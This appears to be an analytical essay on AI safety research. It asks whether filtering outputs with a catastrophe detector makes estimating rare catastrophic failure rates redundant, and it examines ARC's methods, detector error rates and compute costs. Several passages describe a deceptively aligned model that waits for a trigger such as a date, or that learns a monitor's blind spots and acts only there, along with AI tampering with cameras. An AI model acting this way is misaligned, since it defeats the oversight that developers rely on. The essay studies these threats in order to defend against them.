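# Does a reliable catastrophe detector make estimating rare AI failures redundant?

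## The model, the detector and the probability to be estimated

Low probability estimation is a branch of AI safety research that tries to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic when the chance is too small to show up in testing. Researchers assume they have a catastrophe detector, a procedure that examines a model's proposed output and returns 1 if it predicts that the output would cause large-scale harm, and 0 otherwise. Anyone with such a detector could also run it on every output and block whatever it flagged, which might make the estimate redundant. Whether it does depends largely on what else researchers assume about the detector and what they want the estimate for.

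The scenario behind much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which the organisation (ARC for short) published in September 2024. M is a powerful AI engineering assistant. A user gives it a description of a project, x, and it replies with a suggested action, M(x). The fear is that for some rare x the suggestion would lead to large-scale harm; ARC's example is the creation of a doomsday device. Write D for the distribution from which the project descriptions come, and C for the catastrophe detector. The quantity ARC wants is then

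Pr [ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn at random from D,

or in words, the probability that the detector flags the assistant's answer to a randomly drawn request. C sees only the suggested action here. ARC notes that one could hand it the request as well, since some actions are hard to judge without it, and that nothing else in the set-up would change.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) states the problem more generally. Given a model and a formally specified distribution of inputs, the task is to estimate the probability that the output has some yes-or-no property, even when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. The property can be anything a program can compute. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, shows how to turn "M writes buggy code" into such a property.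 GPT-4 is given M's output and asked whether the code contains bugs, and the event counts as having happened if the reply ends in YES. GPT-4 will get some of these wrong, but the probability of a YES is still well defined, and the methods estimate that probability rather than the true frequency of bugs.

The same gap opens up between catastrophes and flags, so there are four rates to keep apart.

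| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| q | catastrophe rate | the probability that an output of the model is in fact catastrophic |
| m | miss rate | the probability that the detector stays silent on an output that is catastrophic |
| a | false alarm rate | the probability that the detector flags an output that is harmless |
| p | flag rate | the probability that the detector flags an output, rightly or wrongly |

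ARC's formula gives the flag rate, p = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)a, where q is the probability of a catastrophe, m is the fraction of catastrophes the detector misses, and a is the fraction of non-catastrophes it flags. The first term covers the catastrophes that the detector catches and the second covers its false alarms. A perfect detector has m = a = 0, so p = q. With an imperfect detector, misses lower p and false alarms raise it. When q is tiny, even a very small a can be much larger than q, in which case most flags are false alarms.

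ARC calls a behaviour catastrophic only if it must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. It considers a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian merely undesirable. Societies tolerate traffic deaths at some low frequency, and an ordinary count of failures may be good enough for serious harms of that kind. When even one occurrence is too many, the acceptable failure rate depends on how many times the model will run.

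### What ARC assumes about the detector

ARC asks two things of C. It should have a reasonable chance of catching everything M might output that people would consider a catastrophe. It should also leave room for a useful M that almost never triggers it, which rules out the detector that flags everything. (The main text of the 2024 post has a stricter version, in which M never triggers C; the appendix loosens it.)

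"A reasonable chance" is a weak requirement. In the discussion beneath *estimating tail risk in neural networks*, ARC's side replied that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be fine. A detector that poor would be close to worthless as a runtime filter, which checks every output before it takes effect and blocks whatever it flags. The system's fallback is what it does in place of a blocked output. ARC's scenario also assumes that it is practical for developers to use C in training but not to filter everything M produces.

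By default, ARC imagines building C from a second AI system, weaker than M but trusted, that examines M's suggestions. To help the weaker system keep up, ARC would give it more time to think than M had, so that it could go through an action piece by piece. It could ask M what the parts of the action are for and look for inconsistencies in the answers. It could also run experiments to test M's claims and look for side effects. It would be allowed to be conservative, flagging any part of the action it did not understand. In a later version, from Eric in *ARC progress update* (2025), a group of GPT-5s deliberate together and investigate whether M is doing anything suspicious.

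Nobody has built a detector that meets the two conditions, and ARC wrote in 2024 that it did not know how to. If M is much smarter than its examiner, it may suggest a catastrophic action that the examiner has no chance of recognising, and Eric concedes the same about the group of GPT-5s. There may also be harmless actions that set off C, just as adversarial inputs can often make image classifiers misclassify almost arbitrarily.

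The Alignment Research Center (ARC) deliberately left this problem for later. It thought the estimation methods were more likely to fail than the search for a specification of catastrophe worth estimating, so it worked on the methods first. It hoped to get a sturdier detector from mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposed technique for distinguishing actions that look benign because they are benign from actions that look benign because M chose to make them look that way. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher admits to being unable even to begin to articulate how the technique would work. The researcher also reports that it has mostly been set aside for now, so the detector in this debate is still hypothetical.

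### Why clean test runs prove so little

If we have a reliable detector, the obvious way to measure p is to draw inputs from D, run M and C on each, and count the flags. This method, naive sampling, works well for common failures, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of p when the count is zero.

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs produce no flag is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, this gives p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one flag more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and people who monitor the safety of medicines use it routinely. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a drug trial finds no case of a side effect, 3/n is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval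 for its risk.

A test that finds no catastrophes gives only an upper limit on their rate. *Low Probability Estimation*, by a former ARC researcher, gives the standard illustration. If there is enough computing power to run the model and the detector on 10,000 inputs, and no catastrophe turns up, the rule of three puts the rate below about 3 in 10,000. The test provides almost no evidence about whether the rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. A model with the first rate would get through 10,000 runs without a flag about 90% of the time, and a model with the second would almost always do so. The result therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.1. Reducing the upper limit to one in a trillion would take three trillion runs without a flag.

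Public safety tests are far smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how high a model's rate of harmful outputs could be despite a perfect score. Zero harmful outputs on 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. Zero on 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviews, gives 0.14%. A model that produces harmful output on one in every thousand prompts would still produce none on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time.

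Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where they regard naive sampling as computationally infeasible. Two families of methods try to improve on naive sampling with the same budget. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reweights the results to estimate the probability under the original distribution. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the probability of a failure from its tail, without finding an example.

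### Why such small numbers matter

Models run far more often in deployment than in testing, so a failure rate that is negligible over a few thousand runs can matter once a model is deployed. Parulekar and Liu remark that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties". *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the probability of failure per query. If the two models that we could not distinguish by 10,000 clean runs each receive a billion requests, the first should fail about 10,000 times. The second, with a failure rate of one in a trillion, has an expected 0.001 failures, so it will most likely not fail at all. If the failures are catastrophes in ARC's sense, the first model is unusable and the second may be acceptable.

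The multiplication assumes that requests in deployment resemble those in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which forecasts how risk grows with the scale of deployment, acknowledges this assumption and expresses the hope that past queries are representative of future ones for many kinds of risk. They may not be, because users try things that the testers never thought of, and some deliberately search for inputs that make the model misbehave, perhaps with more resources than the testers had. A model may also have learned a goal that matched what its developers wanted in training but differs from it in other situations. In any of these cases, an event that was extremely rare in testing can become common in deployment.

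Jacob Hilton, the ARC researcher who co-wrote the 2024 paper, regards this as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities. When he said so in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, a listener asked why the failure rate on ordinary inputs should be any guide to the rate on hostile ones if the worry is that the inputs will change. Hilton was not sure he had a very good answer. He replied that adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them, has the same problem, since somebody has to think up plausible situations in which the model might fail. Estimation makes that job easier because testers need only a distribution that contains the fatal input somewhere, and don't have to produce the input itself. D can therefore be a deliberately wide distribution instead of the distribution of real requests. In that case, p indicates whether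 the model has a dangerous behaviour in it at all, rather than forecasting what will happen in deployment.

That use matters most for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has harmful aims but behaves well while it believes it is being trained or tested. Hilton's toy example is a model that checks, on every input, whether the year is 2032 yet. Until then it does exactly what its developers want, and afterwards it does something completely different. Testers could try to trigger the switch early by changing the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent system would probably spot inconsistencies, partly because the testers do not know who will be president in 2032. They can instead randomise the president's name and every other detail they are unsure of, and hope that the resulting distribution includes an article the model would believe.

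*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, states that AI systems are already fully aware when they are being evaluated, so that part of the scenario is no longer speculative. It adds that a system that simply wanted the widest possible deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned in every test. But it describes current systems as fixated on their short-term goals, so a system that schemes patiently remains a forecast.

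ARC argues that even a deceptive model that is very good at judging whether it is being tested will occasionally get it wrong and act on its real aims. A benign model has no such lapses, and catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by accident. The deceptive model should therefore have a much higher catastrophe rate than the benign one, even if both rates are tiny, and a rough estimate would be enough to tell them apart. ARC adds that the deceptive model need not be able to recognise a test, because it could instead act on its aims at random, very rarely. If it did so in one run in ten billion, a hundred million training runs would expose it with a probability of about 1%, while a hundred billion runs in deployment would cause about ten catastrophes.

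ARC acknowledges a case that this reasoning does not cover. *Low Probability Estimation* describes a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody has yet factored it. Testers cannot put the factors into an input because they do not have them, and a distribution of random guesses would contain them with only astronomically small probability. The estimate of p would be correct and also astronomically small, but the model would still act against its users on the day somebody factored the number. ARC hopes to build into the estimate whatever information the model has about the inputs it will receive, but ARC's former researcher knows of no worked-out proposal for doing so.

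## The objection: filter every output and skip the estimate

A runtime filter might stop the model that fails catastrophically only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. If somebody entered them, the detector would check the model's answer like any other, and the system would block the answer if the detector flagged it. Nobody would need to foresee the trigger or construct an input distribution that contained it. An estimate made before deployment relies on the same detector but gives no useful warning in this case.

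The objection generalises from cases like this one. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. The detector misses almost nothing.
2. It can judge every output before the output takes effect.
3. Blocking an output is always safe.
4. The estimate has no value beyond preventing the harms that the filter would prevent.

If all four are true, a developer who has the detector should run it on every output, and the estimate is redundant.

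Premises 1 to 3 make the filter work, and premise 4 rules out any other reason for wanting the estimate. Defenders of estimation can attack all four. Premise 1 is doubtful if the detector is as poor as the one-in-a-million examiner that ARC would accept, or if a harm is so large that even one miss in a thousand is too many. Premise 2 fails if the check is too slow or too expensive to run on every output, and premise 3 fails wherever the system has no safe fallback. One reply to premise 4 is that a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the risk before there are any outputs to filter. Another is that developers might train the model to lower the estimate, which would change the model itself as well as what reaches the user. These replies show at most that a filter leaves a gap, and defenders would still need to show that a probability estimate would fill it.

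### The same flags, blocked or counted

Suppose ARC's engineering assistant produces a billion outputs a year. One in 100 million of them is catastrophic (q = 10⁻⁸), the detector misses one catastrophe in a thousand (m = 10⁻³), and it flags one harmless output in 100,000 (a = 10⁻⁵). These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system. The volume is modest by current standards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) describes models that people query billions of times a day.

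Every output is either catastrophic or harmless, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible cases. The probability of each case is the probability of that kind of output multiplied by the probability of that detector response given that kind of output.

| | Detector flags it | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic output** | q(1 − m), or 9.99 a year | qm, or 0.01 a year |
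| **Harmless output** | (1 − q)a, or about 10,000 a year | (1 − q)(1 − a), or about 999,990,000 a year |

The column of flagged outputs sums to the flag rate p, about 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ here. The top right-hand cell, qm, is the rate of harmful outputs that get past the filter.

Without the filter, the assistant causes ten catastrophes a year on average, and its chance of getting through a year without any is about one in 22,000. With the filter, the expected number falls to 0.01, so the chance of a catastrophe in any given year is about 1%. To get the same result without a filter, developers would have to reduce q from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹¹ through training. The filter also raises about 10,000 false alarms a year, or 27 a day, and only about one flagged output in a thousand is catastrophic. If blocking is safe (premise 3), most companies could accept that.

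The filter blocks the cases in the left-hand column of the table, and the estimation methods try to measure the probability of those same cases. Let F be the filtered system, which outputs M(x) when C(M(x)) = 0 and the fallback otherwise. As long as the fallback doesn't itself trigger the detector, Pr [ C(F(x)) = 1 ] = 0. ARC's quantity is therefore exactly zero for the filtered system, and we don't need a new method to estimate it. Even a perfect estimate of p for the unfiltered model would not by itself prevent any of the ten catastrophes.

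The estimate relies on the same detector as the filter, so pointing out that detectors are imperfect does not answer the objection. A catastrophe that the detector fails to recognise passes the filter and adds nothing to p, the probability being estimated. The Alignment Research Center accepts this for the worst case, in which a deceptive model M knows which catastrophic actions its examiner has no chance of detecting.

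A filter that satisfied the premises would also cope with the situations for which ARC wants the estimate. It would catch the same fraction of catastrophes however many times the model ran in deployment. Suppose the inputs change because users discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, and q rises a thousandfold. Any earlier estimate would then be out of date. The filter would still stop 999 of every thousand catastrophes, although about ten a year would now get through. A deceptive model that waits years for its opportunity would still have to get its action past the detector.

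This assumes that the miss rate, m, stays at one in a thousand. A deceptive model that could predict the detector's verdicts would wait for an action that the detector would miss, so m could be close to 1 for the actions it took. The estimate would leave out those actions too. It might include the rare times when the model misjudged the detector, and ARC's argument for estimating with a poor detector depends on such mistakes.

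### What "redundant" could mean

Someone who calls the estimate redundant may mean that it adds no safety, adds no information, or is not worth the resources it takes. The argument supports these claims to different degrees.

The premises are meant to support the claim about safety. With the filter running, the remaining harm is qm, and learning p doesn't change q or m. Knowing p can reduce the harm only if someone acts on it, for instance by retraining the model or deciding not to release it. Premise 4 has to exclude those uses or assume that they would prevent no harm beyond what the filter already prevents.

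The estimate adds information mainly before the filter starts running, when there is no log of flags. After a year, the filter in the example would have flagged about 10,010 of a billion outputs, enough to determine p to within about 2%. This is naive sampling on a larger scale than any test could manage, and it uses real requests instead of a guessed distribution. Even the first day's log, with about 27 flags, would give p to within roughly 40%, and an older estimate would add little to that.

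The log becomes informative quickly only because false alarms are common. If the false-alarm rate a were negligible, p would be about 10⁻⁸, and a whole year's log would contain about ten flags. People also can't tell from a count of flags how many were real. They would have to find the ten catastrophes among the 10,010 flagged outputs to estimate q(1 − m). They still wouldn't know the miss rate m, because missed catastrophes never appear in the log. An estimate of p has the same two limitations.

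Estimation may take much less computing power than filtering. Wu and Hilton gave each of their estimation methods a budget of 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs of the model. Filtering a billion outputs takes a billion runs of the detector, about 15,000 times as many. If a method with Wu and Hilton's budget worked on a real assistant, an estimate would take so little computing power compared with the filter that even a small benefit would justify it. But their models had only one to four layers. A method for a large model might need far more computing power, and researchers would first have to invent it. A stronger objection about resources is that researchers' time should go into the detector, which both approaches need and nobody has.

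### Where the filter is obviously enough

The objection holds completely in Wu and Hilton's experiments. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Wu and Hilton chose target tokens at random from those that a model very rarely produces, then tried to estimate the probability that the model would choose the target as its next token. In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton gave the example of "tree", where the model's top choice being "tree" counts as the catastrophe.

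All four premises hold for this catastrophe. The detector only has to compare two tokens, so it takes almost no time and makes no errors, which means m = a = 0 and p = q. When it flags a token, the system can output the model's second choice instead, and leaving out "tree" harms nobody. Probably nobody needs to know in advance how often the filter would replace a token.

Wu and Hilton concede that their restriction to single tokens is unrealistic, because developers worried about particular tokens could easily filter them out. But single tokens are convenient for comparing estimation methods, since researchers can find the true probabilities by brute force. Wu and Hilton did so by running their models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each distribution they studied. The behaviours they worry about involve long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world, such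 as forming a plan and carrying it out.

A filter may well struggle with behaviour of that kind, but Wu and Hilton's more realistic example, a model that writes buggy code, is not a clear case. A developer could run the same GPT-4 check on every program before anyone used it, and asking for a rewrite would usually be a safe fallback. Premise 1 is the weak point because GPT-4 overlooks some bugs, but the estimate leaves out those bugs too.

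Longer and more interactive outputs are also harder for the estimation methods. After Hilton's talk, an audience member said that real threats were likely to be much more complex than a single input that triggers a single bad output, and Hilton agreed. A practical method would have to follow a model through many steps of generated text, and perhaps through calls to a Python program whose results come back to the model, which he admitted sounded "scarily ambitious". Wu and Hilton's results come from a setting where a filter would be enough, and their methods have not yet been shown to work in settings where it would not be.

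### ARC's assumption about cost

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rules out the filter from the start of its 2024 post by assuming that filtering all of M's outputs is "prohibitively expensive". It gives no figures or argument for this, apart from a footnote on a separate problem, that some high-stakes situations have no safe fallback. This assumption contradicts premise 2, and a sceptic could fairly suspect that ARC adopted it because the estimate would otherwise look unnecessary.

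The rest of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) scenario gives some support to the idea that developers would run the detector only in training. A check as thorough as the one ARC has in mind could easily take more compute than producing the output did. Developers might have enough compute to run it on the outputs they sample in training, but not on the far larger number that M produces in deployment. ARC's *Competing with sampling* also has developers build a detector and then use it for adversarial training.

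The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview gives a better reason. ARC's plan requires a mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs, and the overview explicitly allows this function to be slow and impractical. A filter has to run its detector on every output, whereas the estimator ARC hopes to build would work from a description of the model and the detector, without relying on samples of their behavior.

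An example from Wu and Hilton shows how that could be possible. Imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code 256 bits long. Finding an input that produces one particular code is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate, because one can treat the hash as random, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶. If researchers could reason about M and C in a similar way, they could still make the estimate when C takes too much computation to run as a filter.

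So far they can't do this for anything like a deliberating detector. Importance sampling works only if it finds some failures, and somebody has to run C to recognise a failure. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation doesn't need to find failures, but it still fits its distribution to values from actual runs of the model. The event they studied was a single output token, so there was no separate detector to analyse. For now, a slow detector is a problem for both the estimate and the filter, although the estimate needs far fewer runs.

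A commenter under ARC's post raised a sharper version of this difficulty. The commenter asked whether ARC expected the detector to be a large neural network, and if so, how a network that could neither reason in steps nor run programs would carry out the careful checks that ARC had described. If ARC gave up those checks and settled for a single pass of a weak model, with no intermediate reasoning, the commenter thought trusted monitoring would solve most, but not all, of the problems that ARC wanted estimation to solve. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that developers trust checks the outputs of a stronger one that they don't. A single pass of a weak model takes little compute, which would support premise 2.

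Suppose instead that ARC kept the slow, deliberate detector. The commenter doubted that the post's estimation methods could handle it. A model that reasons in words picks one token at a time, and each choice is an abrupt jump that is hard to track with a smooth probability distribution. A useful detector would also have to flag warning signs and then rule most of them out, so the estimation method would need to establish that this reasoning nearly always ends in a verdict of no catastrophe. If the commenter is right, any detector simple enough for the estimate also takes little enough compute to run on every output, so ARC could filter with it instead.

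ARC's side replied that real detectors would probably combine neural networks with things like Python and the scientific literature. It agreed that estimating through a chain of reasoning was harder than estimating through a single pass, but thought the gap was "probably not that bad". It expected a single pass to be very hard already, and the techniques that solved it to be similar in kind to those needed for a chain. For programs like Python, the estimator might use the model's own predictions of what the program would return. ARC's side was hoping for methods that did not exist, so its reply doesn't remove the dilemma, but it does show how ARC might escape it.

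The cost assumption is justified for the detector ARC has in mind, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss filters in general. The examiner in ARC's scenario is less capable than M and could be much cheaper to run. A company facing ten catastrophes a year would also have good reason to pay for a very expensive filter.

ARC's case does not seem to depend on the assumption anyway. When the commenter brought up monitoring, ARC's side didn't mention cost. It disputed premise 4 by answering that monitoring doesn't give developers a model they believe is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and premise 3 by answering that there may be no safe fallback. The commenter partly agreed, saying it would be very nice to have suppressed the catastrophes beforehand if developers lack the time or resources to retrain a model as soon as the monitor catches something. But the commenter asked whether a detector too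 fragile to train against directly would ruin training against the estimate too. ARC's side agreed that the detector would have to be reasonably robust.

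## Which detector errors each use can tolerate

ARC's term "reasonably robust" can describe a detector with only a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe. Such a detector is unreliable, but it may still be good enough for an estimate, because different errors matter for filtering and for estimating.

When a detector is used as a filter, every catastrophe it misses takes effect, so the miss rate m has to be tiny. A false alarm only blocks a harmless output, and where that does little harm, developers can tolerate many of them. An engineering assistant that refused one harmless request in a thousand would be annoying, but people would still use it.

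Estimation, by contrast, tolerates misses better than false alarms. Misses lower the flag rate that researchers are trying to estimate, but a dangerous model will still have a higher rate than a safe one as long as the detector catches some of its failures. False alarms raise the flag rate of both models and can hide the difference between them.

### One catch in a million

Suppose the engineering assistant is deceptive and one in a billion of its outputs is catastrophic (q = 10⁻⁹). The detector has a one-in-a-million chance of catching each catastrophe, so the probability that an output is both catastrophic and flagged is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵. At a billion outputs a year, the assistant causes one catastrophe a year on average, and a filter built on this detector would prevent one every million years.

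If ARC is right that catastrophic actions are too complex to take by accident, a benign assistant's catastrophe rate is close to zero and nearly all its flags are false alarms. If these false alarms have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, the deceptive model's flag rate is about a thousand times the benign assistant's, and anyone who could estimate both rates to within a factor of ten could tell the models apart.

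The table compares this detector with the one from the earlier filtering example, in the top row, and with one that has blind spots. The deceptive model can identify those blind spots and acts only there.

| Detector | Catastrophes per year with the filter on | Flag rate, deceptive model | Flag rate, benign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 1 in 1,000; false alarm rate 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁵ |
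| Catches any catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁶; false alarm rate 10⁻¹⁸ | about 1 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Blind to everything the model chooses; false alarm rate 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

The detector in the top row works very well as a filter, letting through one catastrophe in a thousand years. It is nearly useless for telling the two models apart, because their flag rates differ by one part in 10,000. A detector can therefore be good enough for filtering but too poor for estimation, or the reverse.

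With the one-in-a-million detector, the flag rate understates the catastrophe rate by a factor of a million. The Alignment Research Center accepts that estimates based on a weak examiner may be poor approximations to the true rate, and claims only that they would still separate deceptive models from benign ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models used to judge AI agents that handle transactions, gives an order-of-magnitude illustration of the gap between reported and true rates. If a judge that catches about a fifth of defects reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate is between 29% and 56%. In one of the paper's tests the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate.

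A developer with an estimate of 10⁻¹⁵ therefore can't conclude that the model is safe. The estimate is alarming only if it is much higher than a benign model's flag rate, and developers have no certified benign model to compare with. To treat the estimate as alarming, they would need some other reason to believe that false alarms are much rarer than 10⁻¹⁵.

### How rare the false alarms would have to be

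ARC lists two conditions under which its plan fails. In one, benign models produce harmless actions that fool the examiner more often than deceptive models slip up during training, so the estimate can't separate the two kinds of model. Separating them requires a to be well below q(1 − m).

In the example, the false-alarm rate must be well below one in 10¹⁵. Even at one in 10¹⁵, a detector checking a billion harmless outputs a year would raise one false alarm every million years. ARC's argument that benign models do not cause catastrophes by accident does not show that false alarms are this rare, because it applies to real catastrophes. A harmless action can confuse the examiner without being complex. False alarms may also be more common in testing than in use, because a distribution of inputs wide enough to contain a hidden trigger would also contain many strange inputs of the kind that confuse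 examiners.

Developers can often trade one kind of error for the other. For example, Angell and colleagues count an output as harmful if an automated judge gives it a score of at least 0.75. Lowering that threshold would produce fewer misses and more false alarms, which would suit a filter. Somebody building an estimator would want the threshold high enough that only blatant cases count.

ARC's method for building a detector suits filtering better than estimation, because an examiner that flags whatever it doesn't understand will miss fewer catastrophes but raise more false alarms. The method can still work for estimation if developers can train a useful assistant whose every action the examiner understands. But for estimation, ARC's condition that such an assistant "almost never" triggers the detector would have to mean less than once in 10¹⁵ outputs.

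Researchers could also try to subtract the false alarms. If they know both error rates, they can rearrange the flag-rate formula to get

q = (p − a) / (1 − m − a).

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on it for language models that judge other models' outputs. The correction works well for common events and good judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small, and for ARC's detector the denominator is about a millionth. The numerator is also hard to estimate, because if the false alarm rate were 10⁻⁵, researchers would have to know it to better than one part in ten billion to detect a difference of 10⁻¹⁵.

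Researchers would have to learn the detector's error rates from examples whose true labels they already knew. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from scientific peer reviews were similar. The model wrongly called three of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false alarm rate of 3.2%, and the corrected estimate is set to zero whenever the flag rate is lower than that. Three errors in 94 leave the false alarm rate uncertain by several percentage points, so the method could not reliably detect a true rate of 1%. If a detector caught only one in a million catastrophes, researchers would need about a million labelled catastrophes to observe one catch. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same on the real examples as on the labelled ones, and a deceptive model that takes the detector into account when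 choosing its actions would break that assumption.

### Weak everywhere or blind in places

ARC's figure was for *any particular* catastrophe, not an average over all possible catastrophes. For example, each action the assistant suggests might have a million parts, with one dangerous part in a catastrophic action, and the examiner might have time to inspect only one part. If the examiner picks the part at random, it has a one-in-a-million chance of catching any catastrophe, and the assistant can do nothing to lower that chance. If the examiner always inspects part number 17, it still catches a millionth of all possible catastrophes, but they are always the same ones, and it never catches the rest.

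The two examiners produce the same flag rate, 10⁻¹⁵, when the model places the dangerous part at random. If the model knows about part 17, the random examiner's rate is still 10⁻¹⁵, but the fixed examiner raises only false alarms, so the deceptive model looks exactly like a benign one, as the bottom row of the table shows.

This is ARC's other failure condition, in which the examiner has no chance of detecting some catastrophic actions and the model knows which ones they are. Both parts must hold. A model that knew the fixed examiner's blind spots but misjudged them once in a million attempts would bring the flag rate back to 10⁻¹⁵. So the estimate can still work despite blind spots if the model is slightly unsure where they are. A much smarter model might be sure, particularly if it could run a copy of the examiner and look for actions that pass.

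ARC's example of a weak detector that might still be useful comes from its earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when its visible outputs may mislead. An AI system called SmartVault guards a diamond, and its developers train it to take actions after which the cameras show the diamond in place. A robber, or SmartVault itself, could tamper with the cameras so that they still show the diamond after it is stolen. The developers have no perfect way to detect tampering, but ARC suggests that even a skilled tamperer might make a mistake once in a trillion attempts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, gives an example of such a mistake, in which half-finished tampering leaves the diamond visible on one camera and missing on another.

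Cameras that expose one theft in a trillion are useless as an alarm. But ARC hopes to estimate the probability of detectable tampering and train SmartVault to reduce it, so that the system would learn to protect the cameras even though nobody has shown it a sophisticated attack. This depends on clumsy and flawless tampering having a common cause in the model, and on every method of tampering carrying some risk of exposure. If one method carries no risk and SmartVault knows it, the example becomes the case in part 17.

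The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes using mechanistic anomaly detection to cover C's blind spots. Researchers would first make C robust enough that M could fool it only by thinking deliberately about how to. They would then work out why C normally returns 0 on the training inputs, and build a second detector, A, that returns 1 when C returns 0 for an unusual reason. An output would count as catastrophic if either detector flagged it. If A caught nearly all the catastrophes that C missed, the probability of a true flag would rise from 10⁻¹⁵ to almost 10⁻⁹, and researchers could accept a far higher false alarm rate, though it would still have to be well under one in a billion.

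A would probably add false alarms of its own. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* reports that people at ARC agreed that unfamiliar but harmless events would set it off, but disagreed about how strange those events would have to be. The former researcher expects an alarm whenever a robber brings a somewhat different drilling machine, while colleagues expected only more outlandish events to trigger one. Neither view can be tested without an algorithm, and none exists. The former researcher also doubts that A would reliably catch a deceptive model. Such a model behaves well in training because doing so serves its long-term aims, and it later turns on its developers for the same reason, so there may be nothing unusual for A to detect.

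With a sufficiently capable model, both failure conditions could hold at once. According to *Returning to ARC*, even optimists about monitoring typically expect it to break down at some point, when humans relying on untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even when it is pointed out to them. They may also be unable to tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat or is raising a false alarm. Changing the detector's threshold would then fix neither the filter nor the estimate.

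### Whether this reply changes the subject

Someone who thinks the estimate is redundant can reply that they only claimed developers should filter with a detector and skip the estimate if the detector is reliable. On this view, showing that an unreliable detector has other uses doesn't address the objection.

That is logically correct. The limits of weak detectors don't show that an estimate would still be useful alongside a filter that satisfies all four premises. The top row of the table even strengthens the objector's case, since a detector can satisfy premise 1 and raise so many false alarms that the estimate would reveal almost nothing. The objector also didn't invent the idea of a reliable detector, since *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* refers to the assumption of a "safe and reliable catastrophe detector" when describing ARC's work.

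But estimation researchers don't need a reliable detector, so the objection doesn't show that they assume the very thing that would make their work unnecessary. They need a detector that has some chance of catching whatever the model might choose to do, and that raises false alarms much more rarely than it makes real catches. If developers could build nothing better, that detector would be worthless as a filter but might still be useful for estimation.

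How much this matters depends on whether such a detector is easier to build. One that catches a single catastrophe in a million hardly looks easier, because its false alarm rate would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁵, which is an extraordinary requirement. The reply is more convincing for a mediocre detector. One that caught a tenth of all catastrophes would be a bad filter, since nine in ten would still get through, but true flags would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and the false alarm rate would only have to be well below that. The probability to be estimated would also be only ten times smaller than the lowest that Parulekar and Liu consider, instead of a million times smaller.

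The objector can also try to make the weak detector reliable by running it repeatedly. The examiner that inspects a random part will miss a given catastrophe k times in a row with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵏ, which falls to one in a thousand after about 6.9 million runs. With a false alarm rate of 10⁻¹⁸ per run, the chance of any false alarm over all those runs is still below one in 100 billion. Repetition works when the chance of a catch comes from the detector's own random choices. It doesn't work for SmartVault's cameras, because their small chance of a catch comes from the tamperer's mistakes, and replaying flawless footage reveals nothing new. Where repetition does work, developers can satisfy premise 1 by running about seven million checks on every output, which makes premise 2 the harder one to meet.

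## Whether every output can be checked in time

Premise 2, that the detector can judge every output before it takes effect, can be false for two reasons. Checking every output may take more computing power than a company can afford. Even if the company can afford it, a check may finish only after the harm has happened, and buying more computers doesn't always make a check faster.

### What a filter costs compared with an estimate

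Let N be the number of outputs in deployment, and let c be the compute needed to run the detector once, measured in units of the compute needed to produce one output. A filter runs the detector on every output, so it adds cN units to the N used to produce them. A sampling estimate runs the model and the detector on n test inputs, which takes n(1 + c) units. For the engineering assistant's billion outputs a year and Wu and Hilton's budget of 65,536 runs, N/n is about 15,000, as given earlier.

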